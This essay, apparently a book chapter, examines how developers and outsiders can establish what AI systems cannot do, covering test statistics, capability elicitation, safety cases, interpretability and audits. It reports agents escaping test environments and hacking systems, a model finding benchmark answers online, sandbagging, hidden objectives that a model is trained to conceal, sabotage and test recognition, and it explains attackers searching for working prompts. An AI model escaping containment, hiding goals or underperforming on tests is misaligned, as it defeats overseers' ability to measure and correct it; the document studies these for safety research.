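In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Such incidents involve at least two artifacts, the agent and the test environment, which is supposed to keep the agent's actions away from real computers. The test environment failed to do this because of a fault in either its design or its operation.

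Whether an agent malfunctioned depends on its instructions and on what its training rewarded. If it was told to stay inside and left anyway, it broke an explicit rule. If it was told only to complete a task, and leaving helped it do so, it may have behaved correctly by a standard that lacked an important constraint. This resembles Fourie's example of an agent that acquires resources because its task requires them. Unlike the maker of a locksmith's machine, a developer who gives an agent security skills and an open-ended task has to consider whether it needs an instruction not to leave.

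Here the developers were better placed than anyone else because they had the instructions and the records of what the agents did. The owner of a hacked system could discover an intrusion without knowing that it had begun as a test.

### Easy questions that strong models get wrong

A system can also fail at something so simple that nobody thought to specify it. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google collected 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers grouped the questions into families of four, each with an original question and close variations on it, and gave them to 18 models.

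The results depend heavily on how one counts success. On a single attempt, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they needed only one success from several attempts at a family, they scored 100%. When they had to succeed every time, across repeated attempts and close variants, they averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's most generous and strictest family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

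For the best models, much of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities, as with the 20-token answer. If 97% of single attempts are right and errors are independent, the probability of four correct in a row is:

0.97<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.89

The strict score shows the same occasional errors in a form that matters to people who rely on a system repeatedly, rather than revealing a defect that the single-attempt score completely missed. A hospital that sends out hundreds of summaries a week cares more about whether the system gets them right consistently than whether it can get one right.

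Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues chose the questions partly because a failure by a leading model would be surprising, so the scores do not measure how often these models fail in ordinary use.

It is hard to show that miscounting mugs is a dysfunction, although it looks like one. Floridi and colleagues consider an artifact dysfunctional only if it is less reliable than we can *justifiably* expect for its type. People expect a system that solves advanced mathematics to be able to count mugs, because a person who could solve such problems could certainly count. That expectation comes from experience with people, and the exam is evidence that it does not carry over to models. Every copy of a given model also has the same weakness, so none is less reliable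 than is normal for its type.

Baker's definition is easier to satisfy. If a company advertises that its model can answer questions about photographs, and the model miscounts the mugs in a clear photograph for a competent user, it has failed to perform an intended function in suitable conditions. Under this definition, even one such error is a malfunction, which seems harsh for a system that is right 97 times in 100. If the company hasn't stated an error rate, it is more accurate to call each miscount a prediction error and the pattern of such errors a limit. If the company had promised that its model would count correctly 999 times in 1,000, the same pattern would be a malfunction.

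Google's researchers tested some models they had built and others built by OpenAI and Anthropic. They had to test their own models with the same questions they used for the others.

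## Showing that a system cannot do something

If a model miscounts the mugs in a photograph, that shows it sometimes fails at counting, but not that it *cannot* count. It might succeed with a clearer question, or with a program that enlarges parts of the picture. One set of conditions under which it reliably succeeds is enough to show that it can count.

The claim that a system cannot do something covers every wording of the request, every tool, every computing budget and every change someone might later make to the model. A tester with 20 wordings, 5 sets of tools, 4 computing budgets and 5 fine-tuned versions of the model has 20 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 2,000 combinations to try, and even trying them all would leave out nearly all the possible wordings.

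### Limits that someone can test

Taken literally, "cannot under any conditions" is almost never true of a large network, because enough further training could turn it into something very different. A useful claim has to state how much help the system gets:

- System S, with resources R, does not do task T more often than rate r.

S is a particular version of the model and its software. R covers the prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing power and any budget for further training. T needs a rule for what counts as success. Anyone making the claim must also specify the set of requests of which r is a share.

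The claim about the hospital's system might be that the installed version includes the right disease in its first ten suggestions in no more than 30% of rare-disease cases, when it works from ward notes with no internet access and has one attempt per patient. If it succeeded in only 15 of 100 suitable old cases, the hospital would have good evidence for this claim. Doctors who need a system that is right nine times in ten could then fairly say that it cannot reliably recognise rare diseases under those conditions.

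It is fairly easy to show that a system is unreliable, because even occasional failures are evidence of this, as in Google's exam of easy questions. It is much harder to show that a system almost *never* does something, such as recommending a lethal dose or helping an attacker break into a power station. The rate r must then be tiny, and a tester may see no successes at all.

### What a clean test record shows

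Suppose a system does T with probability r on each trial, and the trials are independent, so the result of one tells us nothing about the next. The probability of seeing no successes in n trials is:

P(no success in n trials) = (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>

Testers usually look for the value of r that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

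The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. It gives a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were higher, the tester would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

| Trials with no success | 95% upper bound on the rate | Events in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100 million |
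| 300 | about 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | about 0.0001% | 1,000 |

The true rate may be well below the upper bound, or even zero. But 3,000 trials without T can't distinguish a system that never does T from one that does it once in 10,000 uses. The second system would get through all 3,000 trials without doing T about 74% of the time, but would do T about 100,000 times in a billion uses.

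The numbers are manageable for less demanding standards. To support the claim that its system omits medicines from no more than one summary in fifty, the hospital would need about 150 summaries without an omission. If it found one omission, it would need about 240 summaries in total.

Small tests leave a lot of room for error. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the American standards institute NIST, reports a July 2026 assessment by the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. K3's overall score was based on a single test, ExploitBench, with 41 tasks, so NIST gave it a wider margin of uncertainty than other models' scores. Even if a model failed all 41 tasks, the upper bound on its success rate would be about 7%, and that assumes the tasks are a random sample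 of the exploits people might want.

A reported rate of zero therefore means little without the number of trials. When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0% of cases. If there were 50 trials, the upper bound on Astra's true rate would be about 6%, and if there were 3,000, it would be 0.1%. The improvement is large either way, but the test doesn't show that Astra is unable to attack an unauthorised target. It presumably could, since it scores 100% at turning known flaws into exploits.

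### When the calculation fails

The rule of three rests on four assumptions, any of which can fail: the trials are independent, the test requests resemble the real ones, the system stays the same, and the tester recognises every success.

Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 wordings, each repeated 100 times. If success depends almost entirely on the wording, the tester has in effect run 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Success can also be hard to recognise. A tester who looks only for complete attacks may record a failure when the model has produced most of one and a skilled person could finish it.

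Users who deliberately search for successes cause the most trouble. Let q(x) be the share of test requests that use wording x, and r(x) the model's success rate with that wording. Random testing estimates the average:

average rate = Σ<sub>x</sub> q(x) r(x)

Someone looking for a way to make the model do T cares about the *largest* r(x), which can be 100% even when the average is close to zero. Suppose one wording in 100,000 works, and works every time. A tester who tries 3,000 random wordings has about a 97% chance of finding nothing. A user whose program tries 300,000 has about a 95% chance of finding one that works. She and anyone she tells can then use it to make the model do T whenever they like. Real attackers may need far fewer attempts, because they can build on wordings that nearly worked.

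Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare behaviour have the same weakness, because an attacker chooses requests unlike the ones in the test.

Testers can search too, and many do. A failed search is evidence of inability only to the extent that it would probably have found the ability if it were there. Let d be the probability that it would have. The odds that the ability exists then change as follows:

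odds after a failed search = odds before × (1 − d)

Suppose a tester thinks a system is as likely to have an ability as to lack it, and then searches for the ability without finding it. If the search had a 90% chance of finding the ability if present (d = 0.9), the probability that the system has it falls from 50% to about 9%. If the chance was only 30% (d = 0.3), the probability falls to about 41%. So a developer who reports a failed search should also have some evidence of how likely its methods were to find the ability.

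### Testing the testers with hidden abilities

One way to test a search method is to hide an ability in a model and see whether the method can find it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the abilities without the password. Because they had hidden the abilities themselves, they knew what a successful search should find.

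A few high-quality demonstrations of the task were often enough to recover a hidden ability fully. Fine-tuning on one task could also recover other abilities that the researchers had locked with the same password, or even with different ones. This helps testers, who may not know which ability they are looking for. The results also suggest that fine-tuning revealed abilities rather than taught them, since a handful of examples would rarely teach a difficult skill from scratch.

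But Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when good demonstrations are unavailable, for instance because the model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating. Experts can't demonstrate an attack that none of them has thought of. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts, but it works by strengthening successes that already occur sometimes, so it can't draw out an ability if every attempt fails.

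The experiments also hid the abilities in only one way, and an ability that goes unused for another reason might respond differently. A model may underperform on a test, so a low score does not always reflect what it can do.

### Improvements after the test

Even a thorough search covers only the methods that exist at the time. When companies were beginning to attach web browsers and other tools to language models, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques that developers apply after initial training. These techniques included tools, better prompts, software that lets a model work in several steps, ways of choosing among several answers, and methods of generating further training data.

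To compare such different techniques, they calculated a *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times as much computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If adding a browser raised a score as much as training with five times the computing power would have, the gain was 5. Most of the techniques had gains above 5 on their benchmarks, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

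These figures show that a model's limits on the day of release may not last, and that many people besides the developer can afford to overcome them. But they come from a review of older systems, so we can't use them to predict how much today's models would improve. Davidson and colleagues also found that different techniques helped with different tasks, so nobody can account for these techniques by multiplying every test result by 5.

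### One model under two test setups

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the software around a model can affect its score. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation in which players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that people needed.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of just 7.8% puzzled its developers, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. They looked through its attempts and traced much of the low score to the test's *harness*, the software that connects the model to the game. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also began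 deleting the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to summarise long histories instead of deleting them. When its engineers switched on both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

The foundation now reports results for two setups. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, a "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for two more recent models.

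| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The amount of reasoning testers allowed also affected scores, but mostly under the standard setup. At the "low" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% with the standard setup and 98.0% with the adapter.

ARC Prize has good reason to keep the standard setup, which compares different companies' models through the same simple interface. It also thinks that a future system with fully general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 70.3% is correct for that setup, but anyone who had seen only the score might have wrongly concluded that the model could not play all these games as efficiently as people do.

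OpenAI's knowledge of how it trains its models probably helped it find the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI did not predict the low score and had to investigate to explain it. Outside programmers can also use the two settings through an interface, so an outsider could have run the same experiment. OpenAI had a motive to look for the cause because the low score made its model look bad, but a developer testing for a dangerous ability might be relieved by a low score and stop looking.

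### Abilities that developers try to leave out

Developers can also try to limit what a system can do by removing the relevant material from its training data. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro to try to make it less useful to hackers. The model is *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download its weights and run or change it.

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws as post-training increased. It traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release, but kept the general programming tasks.

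Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the older K3 solved 33.3%. Constantin (2026) also reported the first two figures in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

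The comparison separates the effect of the missing data from other differences between K3 and its successor. The missing data reduced the ability to exploit flaws but did not eliminate it, probably because many of the skills needed are general programming skills, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

A few more attempts might even cancel out the reduction. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that solved 81% of tasks within three attempts would succeed on about 42.5% of single attempts, because:

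1 − (1 − 0.425)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.81

If all the tasks were equally difficult, the same model would solve about 94% of them with five attempts, more than the version with the security material solved with three. The actual gain would be smaller, because difficulty varies and the model may never solve some tasks. But people who run the model on their own computers decide how many attempts it gets, and they can fine-tune it on the kind of material that Moonshot removed.

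According to Maier, Moonshot wanted to avoid advancing what AI could do in cyberattacks, and it ranked K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is a more modest claim than "this model cannot hack", because the ranking could be true even if all the models were dangerous. Maier also points out that the ranking relies on Moonshot's internal test, so outsiders can't check it.

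### The inability argument

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe to release because it is not capable enough to do serious harm. This argument is usually part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

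*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an *inability argument*, which holds that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it attempted to. Its attraction is that nobody has to predict what the system or its users will try to do. A more detailed version for cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), connects models of the risk to *proxy tasks*, safe tasks that stand in for parts of an attack. In simplified form, the reasoning is:

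1. Anyone who used the system to cause unacceptable harm would do so in one of the ways that the developer has identified.
2. Each of those ways requires the system to perform some of the proxy tasks, or tasks at least as hard.
3. In the developer's tests, the system does not perform the proxy tasks more often than a stated low rate.
4. The tests bring out at least as much ability as anyone will bring out in use.
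5. So the system is not capable enough to cause unacceptable harm.

The conclusion follows if the stated rate is low enough, but each of the four premises is hard to establish. A list of possible harms can be incomplete, just as a list of a model's expected abilities can omit reading Napoleonic ciphers. A developer can ask more people to add to the list, but no test will show that it is complete.

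Proxy tasks work best when they are easier than the real task. If a model can't exploit a flaw when it has the source code and a hint, it will probably do no better with neither. However, a task that is easier for people may not be easier for a model. Models that solve advanced mathematics can miscount mugs. A model might therefore fail a simple proxy task because of a peculiar weakness, then manage a real attack using a method that avoids that weakness.

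Statistics can support the claim about test results, within the limits of the sample. The claim that the tests bring out enough of the system's ability is usually the weakest, because it has to hold for other people's future efforts as well as the developer's own. A 30-point difference between two setups, like GPT-6.2 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, could determine whether a model passes. For an open-weight model, the developer would have to consider everyone who might download it, including teams with much larger budgets.

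The inability argument is still much better than a bare statement that a model "cannot carry out serious cyberattacks", because a critic can see which premise to attack. *Safety cases for frontier AI* rightly does not claim that a case built like its sketch would be sufficient or sound, even for systems of the near future. In safety engineering, people maintain a safety case from the start of a system's development until the system is retired. A developer following that practice would have to reopen an inability argument whenever someone published a better harness or a cheaper way to fine-tune the model.

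Sometimes a developer cannot make this argument because of its own test results. After OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity ability in Astra, it could no longer argue that the model was incapable of causing that kind of harm, and had to rely on security measures and other safeguards instead.

### Limits that do not rest on failed attempts

Developers can also establish a limit without searching for exceptions. The strongest method is *formal verification*, which proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range.

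Consider a very small network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1:

h<sub>1</sub> = max(0, a − b), h<sub>2</sub> = max(0, b − a), y = h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub>

We can prove that the system's output y never exceeds 1. If a is at least as large as b, then h<sub>2</sub> is 0 and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, then h<sub>1</sub> is 0 and y = b − a, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, so no user can find an exception.

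Guy Katz and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this reasoning to prove properties of small networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each unit of this type can be on or off, so a network with n units can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> cases to check, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> for 300 units. Verification programs can rule out large groups of cases at once, but the work can still grow too fast for large networks.

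Proving that a language model cannot do something also requires an exact statement of the property to be proved. "The output never exceeds 1" is exact, but nobody knows how to write "the model never gives dangerous advice" as a formula about the model's weights and inputs.

Developers can sometimes avoid both problems by proving something about the conventional software around the model. Suppose the hospital's developer adds a short program that blocks any draft summary naming a medicine that is on a fixed list but not in the patient's notes. If the program is correct, no summary that leaves the system can contain such a medicine, whatever the model writes. A misspelt name might still get through, but engineers can state exactly what the proof covers.

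Premise 4 of the argument from making is much more plausible for a limit of this kind. The developer knows the limit from the design, as the designer of a pressure cooker knows roughly what pressure the pot will hold. But anyone who reads the program can check the same reasoning, so knowing the limit does not depend on having made the program.

Restricted access can also support a "cannot" claim. A summariser with no connection to the hospital's prescribing software can't change a prescription by itself, though it could mislead a doctor into changing one. The claim is only as reliable as the barrier. Constantin reports that in August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. Still, engineers can usually examine a barrier more easily than they can interpret billions of weights.

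Some limits follow from the task itself. Suppose one of 5,000 sealed records, chosen at random, contains an error, and a system may open only 100 of them. If nothing on the outside distinguishes the records, the system has at most a 2% chance of opening the faulty one, however intelligent it is. Nobody has to run a trial to establish this limit, but it no longer holds if the records' sizes or dates give the system a clue.

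Where none of these methods is available, a developer can rely on a safety margin, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. For example, a developer might estimate from a trend across many models that a dangerous task would need a model trained with 10,000 times as much computing power as its current one. If two improvements each helped as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute (a "compute-equivalent gain" of 20), and their effects multiplied, the total gain would be 400. The model would still fall short by a factor of 25, so the developer would not need to have found the best possible prompt.

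The estimate could be wrong, because some abilities don't follow the trend and Davidson and colleagues found some gains larger than 20. But a wide margin is reasonable evidence, which is why we can be confident that a very small language model will not design a working attack on a well-defended network, even though nobody has tried every prompt.

Margins are harder to maintain for the most capable models. About three months after the American and British assessment of K3, K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's test, up from K3's 33.3%. According to Maier, the newer model had the same base as K3 and differed mainly in its post-training. Anyone who had used K3's score to argue that the model was safely below some threshold would have needed to specify how much further training the argument allowed for.

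## What developers know that outsiders do not

Moonshot trained its model without security material, then trained a second version with it and compared the two to find out how much the first had lost. An outsider could not have done this, because it took Moonshot's data, its training programs and a lot of computing power. Developers have many advantages of this kind because they made the model, but these consist of records, access and equipment, which a company could in principle share with someone else.

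Developers also see their models first, and some models never leave the company. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic uses an unreleased model, Model 2, heavily for coding and other internal work, and has no current plans to release it. Only Anthropic's staff see most of what Model 2 does. That is a good reason to listen to what they report about it, but it doesn't guarantee that they interpret what they see correctly.

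### What developers hold

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether the model saw a test's answers; where an odd habit may have come from | Which of many patterns in the data the model picked up |
| Checkpoints (copies saved during training) | When an ability or habit appeared | What caused it |
| Versions without safety training | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | How often the released version would do it |
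| Weights and activations | Some of the steps that lead to an answer; abilities that fine-tuning brings out | Whatever current tools can't read |
| Internal test results | Success rates, including ones the company never published | Tasks nobody tested |
| Usage records | What people ask for and what the system answers | What people did with the answers |

*Activations* are the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular text. Unlike the weights, they change with every input.

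These kinds of evidence are most useful together. Suppose the developer of the hospital's system suspects that it copies the last medicine mentioned in the notes. The developer can search the training notes to see whether the current prescription usually came last, and count how often the mistake occurs in real use. It can also test the system's checkpoints, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as a way to examine how a model's abilities and behaviour change during training. The hospital could find the mistake by writing notes with an old medicine at the end, but it would have to guess at the cause.

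Testing a version of a model without safety training helps evaluators judge what the model cannot do. If a released model refuses to write an attack, a tester may not learn whether it could write one. Developers sometimes share these versions, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists outside evaluations that used them.

A company can also hold evidence it has not examined. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites outside researchers who found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets.

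### How much access adds

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can't learn enough about a system by only sending it queries and reading its answers. No one can try every possible input, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. Auditors also can't study the system's parts separately. With Microsoft's image generator, for example, outsiders could see a tomato in place of a person with a knife but had to infer that a filter was responsible. And a developer who knows the test questions can change the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

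With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail, or fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. By querying the model, the auditor can only collect examples of answers that do or don't seem tailored. It would be stronger evidence against tailoring if the auditor tried to train programs to tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, and none could. Even then, a better program might find the information.

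*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least to be able to query a system. Queries work for any kind of model and show how the system would behave in practice. This is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues, since queries can be necessary for an audit without being enough.

How much more an auditor needs depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, how much of the audited model it could access and how many queries it could make.

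One task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was fairly large, while access to the model's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers explain that the outputs already contain the information because the difference is a property of the outputs. The rate at which the hospital's system omits medicines is also a property of its outputs, so the hospital can measure it as well as the developer can if it has enough summaries and the patients' notes.

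Access mattered more for detecting manipulation, in which a dishonest developer reports the model's answer to a different input. A detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. Detectors that saw only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they made. Seeing the model's numerical scores and internal layers raised the detectors' average score by about 0.19.

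For detecting lies by four large language models, most of the benefit came from a single internal layer:

| What the detector had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 conversations, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 conversations, one internal layer | 0.98 |

These detectors were trained on models that followed an instruction to lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie but only 0.67 on kinds that were not in their training data, and extra training examples often made them slightly worse at the new kinds. A developer with full access may therefore become very good at finding only the problem it already knows about.

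### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a goal that other researchers had deliberately put into a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired it. The goal concerned *reward models*, which are programs that score a language model's answers during post-training. The researchers first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented academic paper, attributed to Oxford, that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

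The auditors had to find the goal behind the model's odd behaviour. Chocolate in an omelette recipe was a clue, but an auditor who noticed it still had to work out that the model was producing whatever it had learned that reward models would score highly.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams tried to identify a model's goal without being told what it was, and three found it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries did not. Four teams are a small sample, and the unsuccessful one may have been less skilled or less lucky. The training data also contained documents that practically described the goal, and such documents would not usually exist for a goal that arose by accident.

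Later experiments replaced the teams with AI agents, which can replay the game from the start. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent from Anthropic solved it only 13% of the time and tended to get stuck on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. If runs were independent, at least one of 20 would succeed about 94% of the time, so part of the remaining difficulty may be recognising which agent is right.

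Access to more training data did not always help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with access to only the pre-training text often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. Agents that could also search the post-training data did worse, because they expected to find the cause there and spent most of their searches on it.

The researchers who trained this model knew its objective because they had chosen it, while the successful auditing teams had to discover it from evidence. When a model picks up a goal by accident, everyone at the company starts without knowing the goal and has to discover it as the auditors did.

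*AuditBench* tested auditing tools on a larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. The researchers had trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and offered up to ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs by chatting alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals. This tool used a second model to write many varied text openings, which the model under investigation then continued.

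No interpretability tool did as well, and one that pushed the model's activations towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%. It often made models claim faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable investigator might use the internal evidence better. The best tool required sending the model raw text outside the usual chat format, which chat pages don't normally allow.

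Even extensive access may not be enough. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that testers who could examine and further train a set of models still misjudged most of them when looking for hidden abilities. Anthropic did better in an easier trial of its own methods, where the task was to find models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide what they were doing. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not wrongly accuse two harmless models.

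### What interpretability can tell a developer

*Interpretability*, the study of a model's internal workings, can help a developer tell a real ability from a lucky or memorised answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed it with "Austin", which it could have memorised. But when the researchers swapped internal activity associated with Texas for activity associated with California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So the model was at least partly working out the state first and then its capital.

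The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They could therefore explain how the model did some particular things, but could not have used the method to list everything the model can do.

A newer method, the *natural language autoencoder*, produces descriptions in ordinary words. One language model receives the activations at some point in a text, a list of numbers *h*, and writes a short description of them. A second model reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers, giving ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to *h*. If h̄ is the average list of activations, the share of the variation that survives the process is:

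share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions lost 20% to 40% of the variation.

The researchers used the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use, and rarely any other foreign language.

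This pattern suggested a fault in the training data. Perhaps someone had translated the questions into English and left the answers in the original language. The researchers searched the data and found examples like this. Anthropic had had these examples all along without knowing how they affected the model.

Despite this success, the descriptions contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and training did not reduce it. General themes were right more often than details. For example, a description might correctly mention a Korean dynasty but include a made-up reference to a particular book. When the researchers edited "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-finished poem and fed the change back into the model, the rhyme changed only about half the time. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and then checking those by other means, as they did with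 the Russian answers.

The method did help AI agents identify the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' model without access to the training data. *Sparse autoencoders*, an older tool that breaks activations into features, did not reliably help. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) explains that these tools recover a concept less reliably if it rarely appears in the text used to build them. A developer relying on one to check what its system represents about rare diseases could easily miss the concepts it was looking for.

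Interpretability can also cast doubt on a developer's other evidence. In 10 of 16 sets of test conversations, the descriptions suggested more than 5% of the time that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test. In seven of those sets, the model's written answers never mentioned it. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the developer's internal test results may not reliably predict its behaviour in ordinary use.

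### Open-weight models as a test

Much of the research in this section concerns models that the researchers did not make. Sheshadri and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 for most of their experiments, and Goyal and colleagues studied lying by models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. This suggests that making a model does not in itself give developers a special understanding of its internal workings, since they should keep that advantage after publishing the weights.

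The developers of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, say in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that they do not claim to understand the models' internal behaviour. A method for detecting made-up statements worked on a Llama model but at first failed on theirs, because activations in the Apertus model grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. Once researchers corrected for this, the detector scored 0.90 on a scale from guessing to perfection. Anyone who downloads the weights can repeat the measurement.

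Interpreting a model looks like ordinary science. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an interpretation should be falsifiable, reproducible by others and able to predict what the model will do in new conditions. Developers have to meet these requirements too. Lindsey and colleagues' account of the Dallas answer is convincing because the change they made inside the model produced "Sacramento", as predicted, and it would be just as convincing if an outsider had made the prediction.

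Developers keep some of their advantage when they publish only a model's weights. An outsider studying Llama might suspect that some training examples were badly translated, but could not search Meta's data to check. An outsider studying Olmo 3 could, because the Allen Institute published the data too. Repeating Olmo 3's training with one change would still take more computing power than most people have. Developers also gain experience that their documents may not record. This experience probably helped OpenAI's engineers explain GPT-5.6 Sol's low score at puzzle games, but other people who train similar models can gain similar experience.

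Even after a company has published everything, it knows better than outsiders what it was trying to do. This is the part of the maker's-knowledge tradition that still applies to trained AI systems. A developer's knowledge of its own aims explains why it chose its training data better than it explains what the model learned from that data.

### What outsiders know better

Outsiders have evidence of their own. A family doctor who receives a discharge summary may notice that it still lists a tablet the patient stopped taking in March. The patient may know that she took both the old medicine and the new one for a week, because the summary had told her to take both. The developer's usage records contain the summary but don't show that she took both medicines.

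Specialists can recognise errors and abilities that developers would not know to look for. A ward pharmacist knows which drug names people confuse, and Tomokiyo knew which old ciphers were unsolved and worth trying. Large numbers of users also try requests that no test team would think of, and they noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days.

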